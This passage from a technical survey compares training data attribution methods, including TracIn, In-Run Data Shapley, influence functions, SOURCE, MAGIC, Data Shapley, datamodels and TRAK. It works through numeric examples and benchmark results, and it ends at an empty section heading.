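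| Example | TSLOO | SGD-influence | Product replaced by identity | TracIn | Exact drop at its own step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.124 | 0.115 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.219 |
| C | −0.162 | −0.187 | −0.249 | −0.235 | −0.282 |
| B | 0.246 | 0.212 | 0.212 | 0.282 | 0.246 |

The exact drops add up to 0.183, the amount by which the query's loss fell, from 0.693 to 0.510. B's drop equals its TSLOO because B came last. A's drop is much larger than its TSLOO because it measures A's effect before C and B weakened it.

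Pruthi and colleagues see an advantage in this when the data contain copies. Deleting one copy may change almost nothing even if the copies together matter a great deal, so leave-one-out would give each a score near zero. The three-step run illustrates this if A and B are two appearances of the same example. Their TSLOO values add up to 0.37 and their exact drops add up to 0.466, while removing both raises the loss by 0.464. The sum of the drops is this close because C does almost the same harm whether or not A comes before it. It would be less accurate if removing the copies changed how the model learned from the rest of the data.

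Computing TracIn at every step would mean replaying the run, so Pruthi and colleagues use a version called TracInCP that needs only $k$ saved checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z; q) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i \, \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, q)^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z).$$

This assumes that the model visited every example exactly once between checkpoints. Every example therefore gets a term for every checkpoint, and two copies of a text always get the same score. Pruthi and colleagues regard ignoring the order of examples as an improvement, because another run would use a different order. But the assumption is false in a run of one epoch with two or more checkpoints. A document from the last batch would get credit at checkpoints saved before the model had trained on it.

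Each query needs one gradient per checkpoint, plus dot products with the training gradients at those checkpoints. The choice of checkpoints affects how closely the estimate matches step-by-step TracIn. In a 240,000-parameter network trained on MNIST, a single checkpoint from the middle of the run gave a closer match than the last one, because gradients are small once the loss has levelled off.

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracInCP mainly on finding mislabelled images. They mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR10 training images and ranked every training image by its influence on its own loss, an influence that tends to be high for outliers. The first 20% of the ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images, compared with less than half for influence functions. On MNIST, the first-order approximation of the drop in loss at each step had a Pearson correlation of 0.978 with the true drop.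 Neither result shows how well TracIn predicts the effect of leaving an example out of training.

### Dividing each step's progress among its batch

The exact drop in loss can be attributed to a single example only if the batch contains just that example, and Hammoudeh and Lowd point out that training with one-example batches would be far too slow in practice. Pruthi and colleagues found no obvious way to divide the exact drop among the examples in a larger batch, so they divided its first-order approximation.

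*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) divides the drop in validation loss using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's profit among its members. Each member's share is the amount it adds to the profit when it joins the group, averaged over every order in which the members could join. The paper's method, In-Run Data Shapley, applies this rule to each batch separately, where the profit of a subset is the drop in validation loss that the update would have produced if it had used only that subset.

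To first order, the drop is a sum with one term for each example, so the order in which examples join makes no difference. Each example receives its own term, which is its TracIn score. Wang, Mittal and colleagues call this sum the "TracIN-Ideal" score, although Pruthi and colleagues use that name for the exact drop.

The second-order approximation adds an interaction between examples. If $H_t^{(q)}$ is the Hessian of the query's loss at step $t$, and a positive value means that the example helped, the value of $z$ at that step is

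$$\eta_t \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, q)^\top \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z) - \frac{\eta_t^2}{2} \, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)^\top H_t^{(q)} \, G_t(\theta_t).$$

Suppose an example is alone in its batch and the second term lowers its value by 0.03. If the batch also contained an exact copy, $G_t$ would be twice as large and the term would lower the value of each copy by 0.06. In the three-step run, where no batch has more than one example, the second-order values of A, C and B are 0.219, −0.281 and 0.246, almost the same as the exact drops.

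Wang, Mittal and colleagues say that an example's value falls if the training set contains many similar ones. However, the interaction term covers only examples in the same batch, so a copy in another batch can affect the value only by changing the parameters used to compute the gradients.

"Data Shapley in One Training Run" also describes the sum of the per-step loss changes as the loss change of a run that used only a subset of the data. But each step's calculation starts from the parameters of the original run, so In-Run Data Shapley, like TracIn, ignores how leaving an example out of one step would change later steps.

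The method's main attraction is its speed. Since the gradient of a linear layer is the outer product $a\delta^\top$ of its inputs and its output derivatives, the dot product of two such gradients is

$$(a_1^\top a_2)(\delta_1^\top \delta_2).$$

Training already computes these vectors. The software adds the validation example to the training batch, runs one backward pass and multiplies the two small dot products, without building a separate gradient for each example. It then updates the model using only the training examples. Computing first-order values this way while training GPT-2 took almost the same time as ordinary training, and computing second-order values about doubled the training time.

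The validation data must be available before training, because the software scores each example during the run. For queries made after training, Wang, Mittal and colleagues suggest approximating the scores from saved checkpoints. They also use the SGD formula to approximate Adam, because the technique does not work with Adam's division by the running average.

In one experiment, they trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, then removed every text with a negative value (about 16% of the texts under the second-order formula) and trained again. The new model reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. Removing texts according to influence functions sped up training slightly less. This shows that the values can identify unhelpful text in bulk, but the experiment does not test the value of any single text.

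In another experiment, Wang, Mittal and colleagues searched for a training document using a validation text that shared only its topic. The document's average rank among about 320,000 was 142 with the second-order formula and 292 with influence functions. BM25, a search method based on shared words, ranked it about 20,900th. They conclude that data can contribute to an output even if the model doesn't copy it, and that some data owners should therefore receive royalties for such outputs. The ranking supports the weaker claim that the two texts have similar gradients. Measuring how much the document contributed would require training without it.

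### Freezing the run at its end

The influence function also has a place among these methods. It equals an average SGD-influence score in a run where nothing changes from step to step. Wang, Song and colleagues use this average to connect it to Data Value Embedding. The derivation needs five assumptions:

1. The example appears once, and is equally likely to appear at any of the $T$ steps.
2. Its gradient is the same at every step as at the final parameters, $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z^*)$.
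3. The learning rate $\eta$ is constant, and every batch of $b$ examples has the same Hessian $bH$, where $H$ is the average Hessian of the training set at the final parameters.
4. All eigenvalues of $H$ are positive, and $\eta b$ times the largest is below 2.
5. The run is long enough for $(I - \eta b H)^T$ to be close to zero.

Under the second and third assumptions, an occurrence at step $s$ shifts the final parameters by $\eta (I - \eta bH)^{T-1-s} g$. Averaging over the steps gives a geometric series:

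$$\frac{1}{T} \sum_{s=0}^{T-1} \eta \,(I - \eta bH)^{T-1-s} g = \frac{1}{Tb} \big[ I - (I - \eta bH)^T \big] H^{-1} g.$$

The fourth and fifth assumptions make the term in brackets equal to $I$. In a run of one epoch, $Tb$ is the number of training examples $n$, which leaves $\tfrac{1}{n} H^{-1} g$. Its dot product with the query's gradient is the influence function. With several epochs, each occurrence of an example has a smaller average effect, but the sum over all its occurrences is the same.

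Under the first assumption, the score does not depend on the order of the data. Under the second, it does not account for any difference between the model when it trained on the example and the final model. Gradients and curvature change greatly during pretraining, which violates the second and third assumptions, and neural networks often violate the fourth.

Dropping the fifth assumption explains why damping can help. In a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a run of finite length replaces $1/\lambda$ with about

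$$\frac{1 - e^{-\eta b T \lambda}}{\lambda} \approx \frac{1}{\lambda + 1/(\eta b T)}.$$

Bae, Lin and colleagues derived this approximation, which is the damped inverse with a damping constant of $1/(\eta b T)$. If $\eta b$ is 0.1 and the run has 100 steps, the constant is 0.1. In a direction with eigenvalue 0.001, the undamped inverse is 1,000, but the run is only long enough to reach 9.95. The damped inverse gives 9.90. Users can therefore choose a damping constant based on the run's length and learning rate instead of by trial and error.

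### Averaging the curvature within segments

SOURCE, the method Bae, Lin and colleagues built on this derivation, freezes the run in several places instead of only at the end. It divides training into $L$ segments and assumes that gradients and Hessians keep the same average throughout each segment and vary independently from step to step. Let segment $\ell$ have $K_\ell$ steps, an average Hessian $H_\ell$ per example, and an average gradient $g_\ell$ for the example in question. Let $\eta_\ell$ be the learning rate applied to the average gradient of a batch, which is $b$ times the rate for the plain sum. SOURCE then computes

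$$S_\ell = e^{-\eta_\ell K_\ell H_\ell}, \qquad r_\ell = (I - S_\ell)\, H_\ell^{-1} g_\ell,$$

where $e$ raised to a matrix applies the exponential to each eigenvalue. The vector $r_\ell$ is the result for a frozen run, applied to one segment. The matrix $S_\ell$ replaces the propagation product for all the steps of that segment. The estimated shift in the final parameters is

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} S_L S_{L-1} \cdots S_{\ell+1}\, r_\ell.$$

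For a model trained on one dataset and then on another, only the first segment's term applies to the first dataset. Suppose the second stage has $\eta K = 2$. It then keeps $e^{-2}$, or 14%, of the shift left by the first stage in a direction with eigenvalue 1, and 98% in a direction with eigenvalue 0.01.

Rather than TSLOO, SOURCE estimates the effect of removing training data averaged over random batch orders, with the initial parameters fixed. Bae, Lin and colleagues chose this target because the effect on a single run can be noisy. The method therefore doesn't require the step at which an example appeared, and it can't distinguish two copies of an example in the same segment.

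The SOURCE experiments used six checkpoints, grouped into three segments. They approximated the Hessians with EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and provides eigenvalues and eigenvectors with little computation. Because SOURCE computes gradients and curvature at every checkpoint, it takes about six times as much compute as an influence function with the same approximation. Averaging the parameters within each segment first reduces this to three times. Each new query requires computing the training gradients again, unless the user has stored compressed copies.

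Bae, Lin and colleagues compared the methods on a network trained on a tenth of FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothes. To compute the linear datamodeling scores in the table, they retrained the network on random halves of the data.

| Method | Score from one run |
|---|---|
| HyDRA, fast version | 0.16 |
| TracInCP | 0.20 |
| Influence function | 0.30 |
| SOURCE, averaged parameters | 0.42 |
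| SOURCE | 0.46 |

HyDRA's low score suggests that removing the Hessian loses a lot of accuracy, as Bae, Lin and colleagues conclude. Chen and colleagues, in contrast, found that HyDRA outperformed influence functions. One difficulty for HyDRA is that this test averaged the measured outputs over ten retrainings with different random choices, while HyDRA follows one particular run.

Part of SOURCE's lead over the influence function may come from the choice of damping constant. Bae, Lin and colleagues used $10^{-8}$ for the influence function. The network trained for about 1,900 steps with an effective learning rate of 0.3, and for those values their own single-segment formula gives a constant of about 0.002. The influence function would have been a stronger baseline with that constant.

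SOURCE has a clearer advantage when the influence function's assumptions fail. When models were trained for only three epochs on data with corrupted labels or targets, SOURCE did best and the influence function did worse than TracInCP. SOURCE also did well at estimating how first-stage data affected the final model in two-stage training. But every method's score fell sharply when the test removed only one example, because the randomness of retraining hid the effect.

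For Adam, SOURCE multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix that represents the optimiser's division. Unlike AdamW-influence, it leaves out how removing training data affects the running averages. Bae, Lin and colleagues also warn that gradients and Hessians may change too drastically during large language model pretraining for a few segments to describe them. More segments would help, but each one requires more computation.

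### Keeping the exact product

MAGIC treats the whole training run as a function of the weights on the training examples. Let $f(w)$ be the query's loss after a run in which example $i$ has weight $w_i$ in every batch that contains it. Setting all weights to 1 gives the original run, and setting one to 0 removes that example from every step. The starting parameters, batches and other random choices stay fixed, so $f$ depends only on the weights. MAGIC computes the derivative of $f$ with respect to every weight at the original run. Ilyas and Engstrom call this derivative the exact influence function, although it contains no inverse Hessian and doesn't assume that training reached a minimum.

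The calculation resembles the backward pass of Hara and colleagues, but it follows the optimiser's whole state. For Adam, the state $s_t$ contains the parameters and both running averages. Let $h_t$ be the function that turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$. The algorithm starts with a vector $\Delta$ that holds the derivative of the query's loss with respect to the final state, and visits the steps from last to first:

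1. Differentiate $h_t(s_t, w)^\top \Delta$ with respect to the weights, holding $\Delta$ fixed, and add the result to the scores.
2. Differentiate the same number with respect to $s_t$, and use the result as the new $\Delta$.

With plain SGD, this gives the SGD-influence scores with the sign reversed, because the derivative is for adding weight, not removing it. Unlike earlier work, MAGIC can do this for larger models and other optimisers. It uses the REPLAY algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, which reruns parts of training instead of storing every step.

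Ilyas and Engstrom tested the predictions by removing random subsets of the data and repeating the run with everything else unchanged. When they removed 1% of an image classifier's CIFAR10 training data, MAGIC had a linear datamodeling score of 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best of the other methods. When they fine-tuned the language model Gemma-2B on instructions and responses, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods were no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the size of the loss, while the other methods' predictions were not of the right order of magnitude.

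The test compared MAGIC with an influence function that uses EK-FAC and with TRAK, which treats the finished network as a linear model. Both of these methods predict average behaviour over many runs, so the test penalised them for not predicting the random features of one run. It did not establish whether MAGIC's scores carry over to new runs.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each query, which in practice takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One CIFAR10 query took 15 minutes on an A100 processor. The two other methods were 20 to 100 times slower because most of their work does not depend on the number of queries. For 1,000 queries, MAGIC would need the equivalent of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the other methods would need roughly the same computation as for one query.

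MAGIC also needs a smooth training procedure, and standard ones often have to be changed first. Adam divides by the square root of a running average, and the slope of a square root grows without limit as its input approaches zero. For Gemma-2B, Ilyas and Engstrom added $10^{-6}$ inside the square root, which limits the slope to 500. Another option is to train normally for a few hundred steps and start the calculation from there, but the data from those first steps receive no scores.

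Even an exact derivative does not give the exact effect of a removal, because it is the slope of $f$ at a weight of 1, and the slope can change as the weight falls to 0. In the three-step run, halving A's weight raises the query's loss by 0.0595, and the derivative predicts 0.0574. Removing A raises the loss by 0.124, and the derivative predicts 0.115. Doubling the change in weight makes the error more than four times as large.

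The same effect appears in MAGIC's results, where accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom increased the share of removed data from 1% to 20%. They argue that MAGIC is close to the best possible linear predictor because its scores are almost perfect for small removals. Their argument applies to random subsets, in which helpful and harmful examples partly offset each other, and may not apply to a group of similar examples.

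The CIFAR10 run was also short, at 600 steps. The accuracy measured there does not hold for runs as long as the one by Lee and colleagues, where many scores were no longer finite.

### The methods side by side

In the table, order matters fully only if a score depends on both the model at the time of the update and the batches that followed.

| Method | What is stored | Does order matter? | Can queries come later? | Optimiser modelled |
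|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD-influence | Parameters and batches from every step | Yes | Yes, with one backward pass each | SGD |
| Data Value Embedding | One vector per occurrence | Yes | Yes, with one gradient and dot products | SGD |
| HyDRA, fast version | Parameters from every step | Only through the model at the time of the update | Yes, with one gradient and dot products | SGD |
| TracInCP | A few checkpoints | No | Yes, with one gradient per checkpoint | SGD |
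| In-Run Data Shapley | A running total per example | Only through the model at the time of the update | No, except approximately from checkpoints | SGD |
| Influence function | Final parameters | No | Yes | None, because it assumes a minimum |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | Only between segments | Yes | SGD, or Adam with fixed scaling |
| MAGIC | A few full training states | Yes | Yes, for 3–5 times the cost of training each | Any that is smooth enough, including Adam |

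## How retraining and ensemble methods differ

The methods compared so far score examples using the record of one training run. Retraining methods instead compare many models, and ensemble methods average gradient-based scores over several trained models. Most of these methods estimate an example's average effect over the random choices made in training, which can differ widely from its effect on a particular model.

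### Expected leave-one-out

Let $\omega$ stand for the random choices in a run, meaning the starting parameters and the order of the batches. Let $\theta(D, \omega)$ be the final parameters after training on dataset $D$ with those choices. The expected leave-one-out value of example $z$ is

$$\mathrm{ELOO}(z; q) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\ell(\theta(D \setminus z, \omega), q)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\ell(\theta(D, \omega), q)\big],$$

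where $\mathbb{E}_\omega$ is the average over random choices. As with TSLOO, a positive value means that the example helps. Expected leave-one-out describes a learning procedure applied to a dataset, while TSLOO holds $\omega$ fixed and describes the model that one run produced.

The three-step run used the examples in the order A, C, B. The table shows the results of training on them in each of the six possible orders, still starting at 0.

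| Example | TSLOO in the original run | Range over the six orders | Expected leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.124 | 0.124 to 0.246 | 0.175 |
| B | 0.246 | 0.124 to 0.246 | 0.175 |
| C | −0.162 | −0.264 to −0.093 | −0.173 |

A and B have the same expected value, 0.175, because they are identical and equally likely to appear in each position. None of the six orders gives A this value, so the average does not match A's effect on any model that training can produce.

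### What it costs to measure an average

Suppose that removing an example raises the query's loss by 0.001 on average, and that the loss varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.02. With $N$ runs on the full data and $N$ runs without the example, the standard error of the difference is $0.02\sqrt{2/N}$. The effect reaches the usual significance threshold of 1.96 standard errors when $N$ is about 3,100. An experiment of that size would still miss the effect half the time, and detecting it 80% of the time takes about 6,300 runs of each kind. All examples can share the runs on the full data, but each needs its own runs without it. With 3,100 such runs per example, 50,000 examples require 155 million runs.

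Replaying a run with the same random choices removes most of this noise. If the effect of the removal has a standard deviation of 0.002 across replayed pairs, 16 pairs are enough. Averaging over pairs still gives the expected leave-one-out value, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. A single pair gives the effect for that run only. The number of pairs needed also depends on how similar the two runs in a pair remain. If a small change grows until the runs differ as much as two unrelated ones, replaying needs no fewer runs than using fresh random choices.

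### Sharing models between examples

Retraining becomes much cheaper if every model provides information about every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained each model on a random 70% of the data. For each training example $i$, they then compared the models that had used it with those that had not:

$$\mathrm{infl}(i, q) = \Pr[\text{correct on } q \mid i \in S] - \Pr[\text{correct on } q \mid i \notin S],$$

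where $S$ is the random subset. This is subsampled leave-one-out, with accuracy in place of loss. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Their error bound puts the typical error with 4,000 models at 0.035 or less for every pair of training and test images. Reaching that precision by leaving out one image at a time would take tens of millions of runs on a dataset of 50,000.

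They looked for test images on which a single training image of the same class raised accuracy by at least 15 percentage points, and found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. When they repeated the CIFAR-100 search with two separate sets of 2,000 models, about 82% of the pairs found with each set were also found with the other. Removing all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs lowered accuracy on the paired test images from 72% to 45%, averaged over 100 runs. The effects are therefore real and recur between runs, although the search selected the strongest ones.

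Subsampled and true leave-one-out can differ when the data contain copies, although Feldman and Zhang describe their subsampled estimates as essentially as accurate as true leave-one-out. Suppose one copy of an image raises accuracy on a query by 60 points and a second copy adds nothing. Removing either copy from the full dataset then has no effect. A random 70% subset omits the other copy about 30% of the time, so subsampled leave-one-out gives each copy about 18 points.

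Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou (2019) introduced in *Data Shapley*, averages over subsets of every size. In-Run Data Shapley applies the Shapley value within each batch of one run, but the original version applies it to the whole training set and retrains models:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[ V(S_\pi^i \cup \{i\}) - V(S_\pi^i) \big],$$

where $\pi$ is the random order, $S_\pi^i$ contains the examples that come before $i$, and $V$ is the performance of a model trained on a given set. Each of the two copies comes first half the time, so each gets 30 points and together they get the full 60. In the three-step example, with $V$ as the negative of the average query loss over training orders, A and B each get 0.199 and C gets −0.225. These values add up to 0.173, which is how much training on all three lowers the loss on average.

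Feldman and Zhang justify their measure partly by its similarity to the Shapley value when each subset contains half the data. They describe the Shapley value as an example's average contribution to a uniformly random subset, but game theorists call that average the Banzhaf value, which is a different quantity. The Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight, whereas the Banzhaf value mostly reflects subsets containing about half the data, because nearly all subsets of a large dataset are about that size. When an example appears three times, each copy gets a third of the credit under the Shapley value and a quarter under the Banzhaf value.

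An exact Shapley value requires a model for every subset, and even 100 examples have about $10^{30}$ subsets. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders and stop adding examples once further ones make a negligible difference. As *Fast-DataShapley* (2025) explains, this truncation works because new data contribute less as the training set grows. *Variance reduced Shapley value estimation for trustworthy data valuation* (2022) gives a formula for the number of orders needed:

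$$m \ge \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\epsilon^2},$$

where $r$ is the range of an example's contributions, $\epsilon$ is the acceptable error and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. If contributions span 10 percentage points, 185 orders estimate a value to within one point with 95% confidence. With 1,000 training examples and no truncation, that takes 185,000 training runs.

### Predicting outputs with a linear model

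Datamodels turn attribution into a regression problem. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, fit a linear function that predicts a trained model's output on one query from a list of which training examples the model used:

$$g(S) = b + \sum_{i \in S} w_i.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the attribution score of example $i$. For CIFAR10, a separate function with 50,000 weights was fitted for each of the 10,000 test images and 50,000 training images. All these functions can be fitted using the same trained models, but ordinary least squares needs at least as many training runs as there are weights in each function. A dataset of this size therefore requires more than 50,000 runs unless the fit makes further assumptions, such as that most weights are zero.

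Datamodels are closely related to subsampled leave-one-out. If each example is included in the subset independently at random, the best linear weight for an example is exactly the difference between the average output with it and the average output without it. Feldman and Zhang estimate that difference directly, so the effects of the other examples in the subset add noise. Datamodels can remove some of that noise because their regression estimates all the effects together.

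Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) use far fewer models in *TRAK*. Because TRAK treats each finished network as linear in its parameters, finding how training data affect an output becomes a regression problem in which the gradients serve as input features. Let $\phi_m(z)$ be the gradient of model $m$'s output on example $z$, shortened by random projection. Let $\Phi_m$ be the matrix with one row of this kind for each training example, and let $p_{m,i}$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct label of example $i$. Averaged over $M$ models, the score is

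$$\tau_i = \left[ \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \phi_m(q)^\top (\Phi_m^\top \Phi_m)^{-1} \phi_m(z_i) \right] \left[ \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} (1 - p_{m,i}) \right].$$

The first factor resembles an influence function with gradient outer products in place of the Hessian. The second factor gives less weight to examples that the models already predict well.

Park and colleagues tested TRAK with ensembles of 1 to 100 models. On CIFAR-2, a two-class version of CIFAR-10, TRAK had a linear datamodeling score of only 0.096 with a single model. This was still higher than the scores of the earlier gradient-based methods they tested, and TRAK's accuracy rose significantly as they added models.

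### What the linear datamodeling score rewards

Let $y_j$ be the output on a query from a model trained on the random subset $S_j$, and let $\tau_i$ be the attribution score of example $i$. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) from the earlier tests is then

$$\mathrm{LDS} = \mathrm{Spearman}\Big( \big(\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\big)_{j=1}^{J},\; (y_j)_{j=1}^{J} \Big).$$

Researchers often train several models on each subset, with different random choices, and average their outputs. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional Training Data Attribution* that, with this averaging, the LDS measures how well a method ranks subsets by their average effect. In their tests, they trained 50 models on each of 20 subsets, each missing 10% of the data, and another 50 on the full dataset, for a total of 1,050 models.

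With this procedure, even a perfect single-run method can score poorly. Suppose a method gives the exact effects of removals in each run, and that these effects have a correlation of $\rho$ between any two runs. If we average the scores from $K$ independent runs, their correlation with the expected effects is

$$\sqrt{\frac{K\rho}{1 + (K-1)\rho}}.$$

| Correlation between two runs | One run | Average of 10 runs | Average of 100 runs |
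|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.71 |

If the effects in two runs have a correlation of 0.2, even the exact expected effects have a correlation of only 0.45 with the effects in one run. This is why MAGIC's replay tests put TRAK at a disadvantage. An LDS is hard to interpret unless we know whether the retrained models used the original random choices or new ones.

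### How much runs agree

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how much leave-one-out effects vary between training runs. They used 150 training images from three MNIST classes and 500 from CIFAR10, so that the sets were small enough to remove every image in turn. They trained ten models on each full set and ten on each version with one image missing, and kept the last five checkpoints of each model. The MNIST experiment took 1,510 training runs for each source of randomness they studied.

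They then tested whether each training image's effect on each test image differed from zero by more than the noise. The table gives average p-values for a small convolutional network, where lower values mean more consistent effects.

| Data | Starting parameters vary | Batches vary |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three classes | 0.331 | 0.025 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.692 | 0.487 |

The starting parameters caused more variation than the composition of the batches. Larger models were also less consistent. When only the batches varied on MNIST, adding a layer to the network raised the average from 0.025 to 0.370, and the average for a vision transformer was 0.786.

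These p-values are more useful for comparing conditions than as probabilities. If no image had any effect, a correct test would give an average of 0.5, so 0.692 is too high. One likely reason is that the calculation treats models trained with and without an image as unrelated, even though they share starting parameters. The formula also counts all 2,500 pairings of 50 models with 50 others as independent measurements, which lowers the p-values.

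Nguyen and colleagues found a few pairs of images with consistent effects in most of their experiments, and they recommend trusting attribution only for such pairs. They also averaged the scores of three simpler gradient-based methods, including influence functions, over the same models, but none of these averages correlated with the average leave-one-out effects. They did not test a method that follows a removal through training, as SGD-influence does.

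Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested such a method on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete. They differentiated exactly through every training step to predict how the network's outputs would change if one training example were removed, then compared these predictions with the outputs of retrained models. The correlation was close to zero for individual runs but approached 0.9 when they averaged both predictions and measurements over hundreds of runs. The original and retrained models used independent random choices, so the high correlation did not come from replaying the same choices. They conclude that leave-one-out is noisy but still valid.

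This may also partly explain the negative result from Nguyen and colleagues, who averaged over only ten runs. With so few runs, noise in the measured effects could hide a method's accuracy. But the positive result comes from one query and a small regression problem, and it took hundreds of runs to detect.

### Blocks of text and families of examples

*MathaMAGICal* tests agreement between runs in small language models. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained these models on web text and four kinds of arithmetic data: worked examples, isolated facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, descriptions in words, and code. They used MAGIC to score blocks of 512 tokens for their effect on held-out problems. Because scores over a full run were useless, as described earlier, the team computed them only over short windows of training continued from saved checkpoints.

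Accuracy fell quickly as the windows grew. For the 86-million-parameter model with batches of 256 blocks, the LDS was between 0.57 and 0.94 for 100 steps, 0.28 for 200 steps and −0.08 for 400. Larger batches gave better results, but Lee and colleagues changed the batch size and the number of steps together in much of the experiment, so the results do not separate their effects. Following the training steps clearly helped within short windows. Multiplying the gradients at the starting checkpoint, without following any steps, scored between −0.08 and 0.21 in six windows where MAGIC scored at least 0.57.

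The rankings did not carry over to other runs. In four windows with identical blocks but a different batch size, optimiser or damping, the Spearman correlations between block rankings ranged from −0.010 to 0.091. Between runs with different random seeds, they ranged from 0.00 to 0.08, and the top 5% of blocks in two runs overlapped about as much as expected by chance. The scores usually predicted retraining well within their own windows, so the low correlations are probably due mainly to real differences in the blocks' effects between runs, rather than to poor estimation.

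Patterns across whole families were much more stable. Worked examples and isolated facts were typically more than twice as common in both the most helpful and the most harmful 5% of blocks as in the data overall, even when the seed or optimiser changed. A likely reason is that blocks from the same family teach much the same thing, so their expected effects are nearly equal. Chance then determines which of them matters most in a given run, while differences between families remain.

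The family results also show that these scores can miss how much the model depends on a whole family of blocks. The two leading families were about equally common among helpful and harmful blocks, so their average scores were close to zero. When Lee and colleagues deleted all the worked examples and continued training for eight epochs, the model solved none of 200 test problems, compared with an average of 148 after they deleted the same number of random blocks. The average fell to 126 after they deleted the isolated facts, to 139 after the code and to about 144 after the descriptions in words.

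The four families ranked in the same order by damage from deletion as by share of the most helpful blocks, but this would happen by chance one time in 24. The worked examples also used the same format as the test problems, so deleting them removed practice with both that format and arithmetic.

### Combining scores from several runs

Averaging accurate single-run scores over independent runs estimates the expected effect, and the table for different values of $\rho$ shows how many runs this may take. If scores from two runs have a correlation of 0.05, which is within the range that Lee and colleagues found between seeds, the average needs 81 runs to reach a correlation of 0.9 with the expected effects. Data Value Embedding would require saved gradients and a separate backward pass for each run. This is possible for a small classifier, but few developers could afford to pretrain a large language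 model 81 times.

Averaging does not correct an error that occurs in every run. For example, if random projection makes the influence of early examples fade too fast each time, the average has the same bias. The evidence from Mlodozeniec and colleagues comes from exact derivatives, so it does not show that averages of DVEmb scores would be equally accurate.

Faster ways of producing many models can also fail. Feldman and Zhang trained only the last layer of 4,000 CIFAR-100 models, on top of a network already trained on the full dataset. This was 720 times faster than training whole networks, but it identified only 38 images whose labels the models had memorised, compared with 18,099. The shared network had already learned from every image, so leaving an image out of the last layer's training did not remove most of its effect.

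Influence functions may take less computation in some cases, because they need only finished models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the derivative of a long SGD run approaches the influence function, except in directions where the loss is flat. Unlike the frozen-run derivation, the proof allows non-convex losses, but it requires the run to settle at a local minimum. In the concrete experiment, the correlation between the derivative and the influence function reached about 0.9 late in training. Developers usually stop pretraining language models well before such a minimum, so the result gives less support for using influence functions on those models.

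Keeping the scores from each run separate preserves information that an average discards. Let $f$ be a run's output on a query and $s$ the change in that output when we remove an example. The removal changes the variance between runs by

$$\mathrm{Var}(f + s) - \mathrm{Var}(f) = 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(f, s) + \mathrm{Var}(s).$$

Removing a training example can have zero average effect across training runs and still make the output of a new model less predictable. This can happen when the removal raises outputs that were already high and lowers those that were low. Computing this change in predictability requires pairing the effect in each run with that run's output.

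Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that such examples are common enough to change rankings. They ranked random subsets of the data by effect on the average output, and again by effect on the variance. The top tenths of the two rankings overlapped by 8% for the concrete data and 11% for MNIST, close to the 10% expected by chance. Among the methods they tested, only the one that differentiated through each run predicted changes in variance well.

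### A benchmark against retraining methods

Wang, Song and colleagues compared Data Value Embedding (DVEmb) with TRAK, the influence function and three retraining methods in the experiment on 1,000 CIFAR10 images with 10% random labels. They used each method to search for the wrong labels, and also trained new ResNet-18 models on the images it rated most valuable. The retraining methods each used 1,000 training runs, while the other methods, including DVEmb, each used one. In the search for wrong labels, a score of 0.5 is chance.

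| Method | Finding wrong labels | Test accuracy, top 20% of images | Test accuracy, top 80% of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Shapley | 0.582 | 31.7% | 57.0% |
| Subsampled leave-one-out | 0.552 | 34.2% | 56.8% |
| Datamodels | 0.520 | 34.2% | 55.9% |
| TRAK | 0.511 | 32.9% | 57.2% |
| Influence function | 0.654 | 32.0% | 58.0% |
| Data Value Embedding | 0.667 | 39.1% | 60.4% |
| Random selection | | 35.0% | 55.9% |

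Data Value Embedding gave the highest accuracy at both sizes, and also when 40% or 60% of the images were kept. Wang, Song and colleagues attribute the weak results of the retraining methods to random sampling and noise between training runs. A thousand is indeed few runs for these methods. It covers a single random order for Data Shapley without truncation, and it gives datamodels only one run for each weight. TRAK also usually needs an ensemble. The benchmark shows that DVEmb was far more efficient on this task, but not that it would beat the retraining methods if they had enough runs.

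DVEmb's advantage in selecting data seems to conflict with the finding that single-run rankings of text blocks did not carry over to other runs. Training on selected images changes the batches, so the scores must have contained something useful for new runs. This may be because some images had wrong labels. A mislabelled image is likely to do harm in almost any run, whereas one block of correct arithmetic can easily replace another. Wang, Song and colleagues instead credit DVEmb's timing information, which can give similar images different scores and so keeps the selection varied. That explanation is less convincing here, since training lasted 50 epochs and every image had many chances to appear early or late within an epoch.

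### Auditing a model and valuing data

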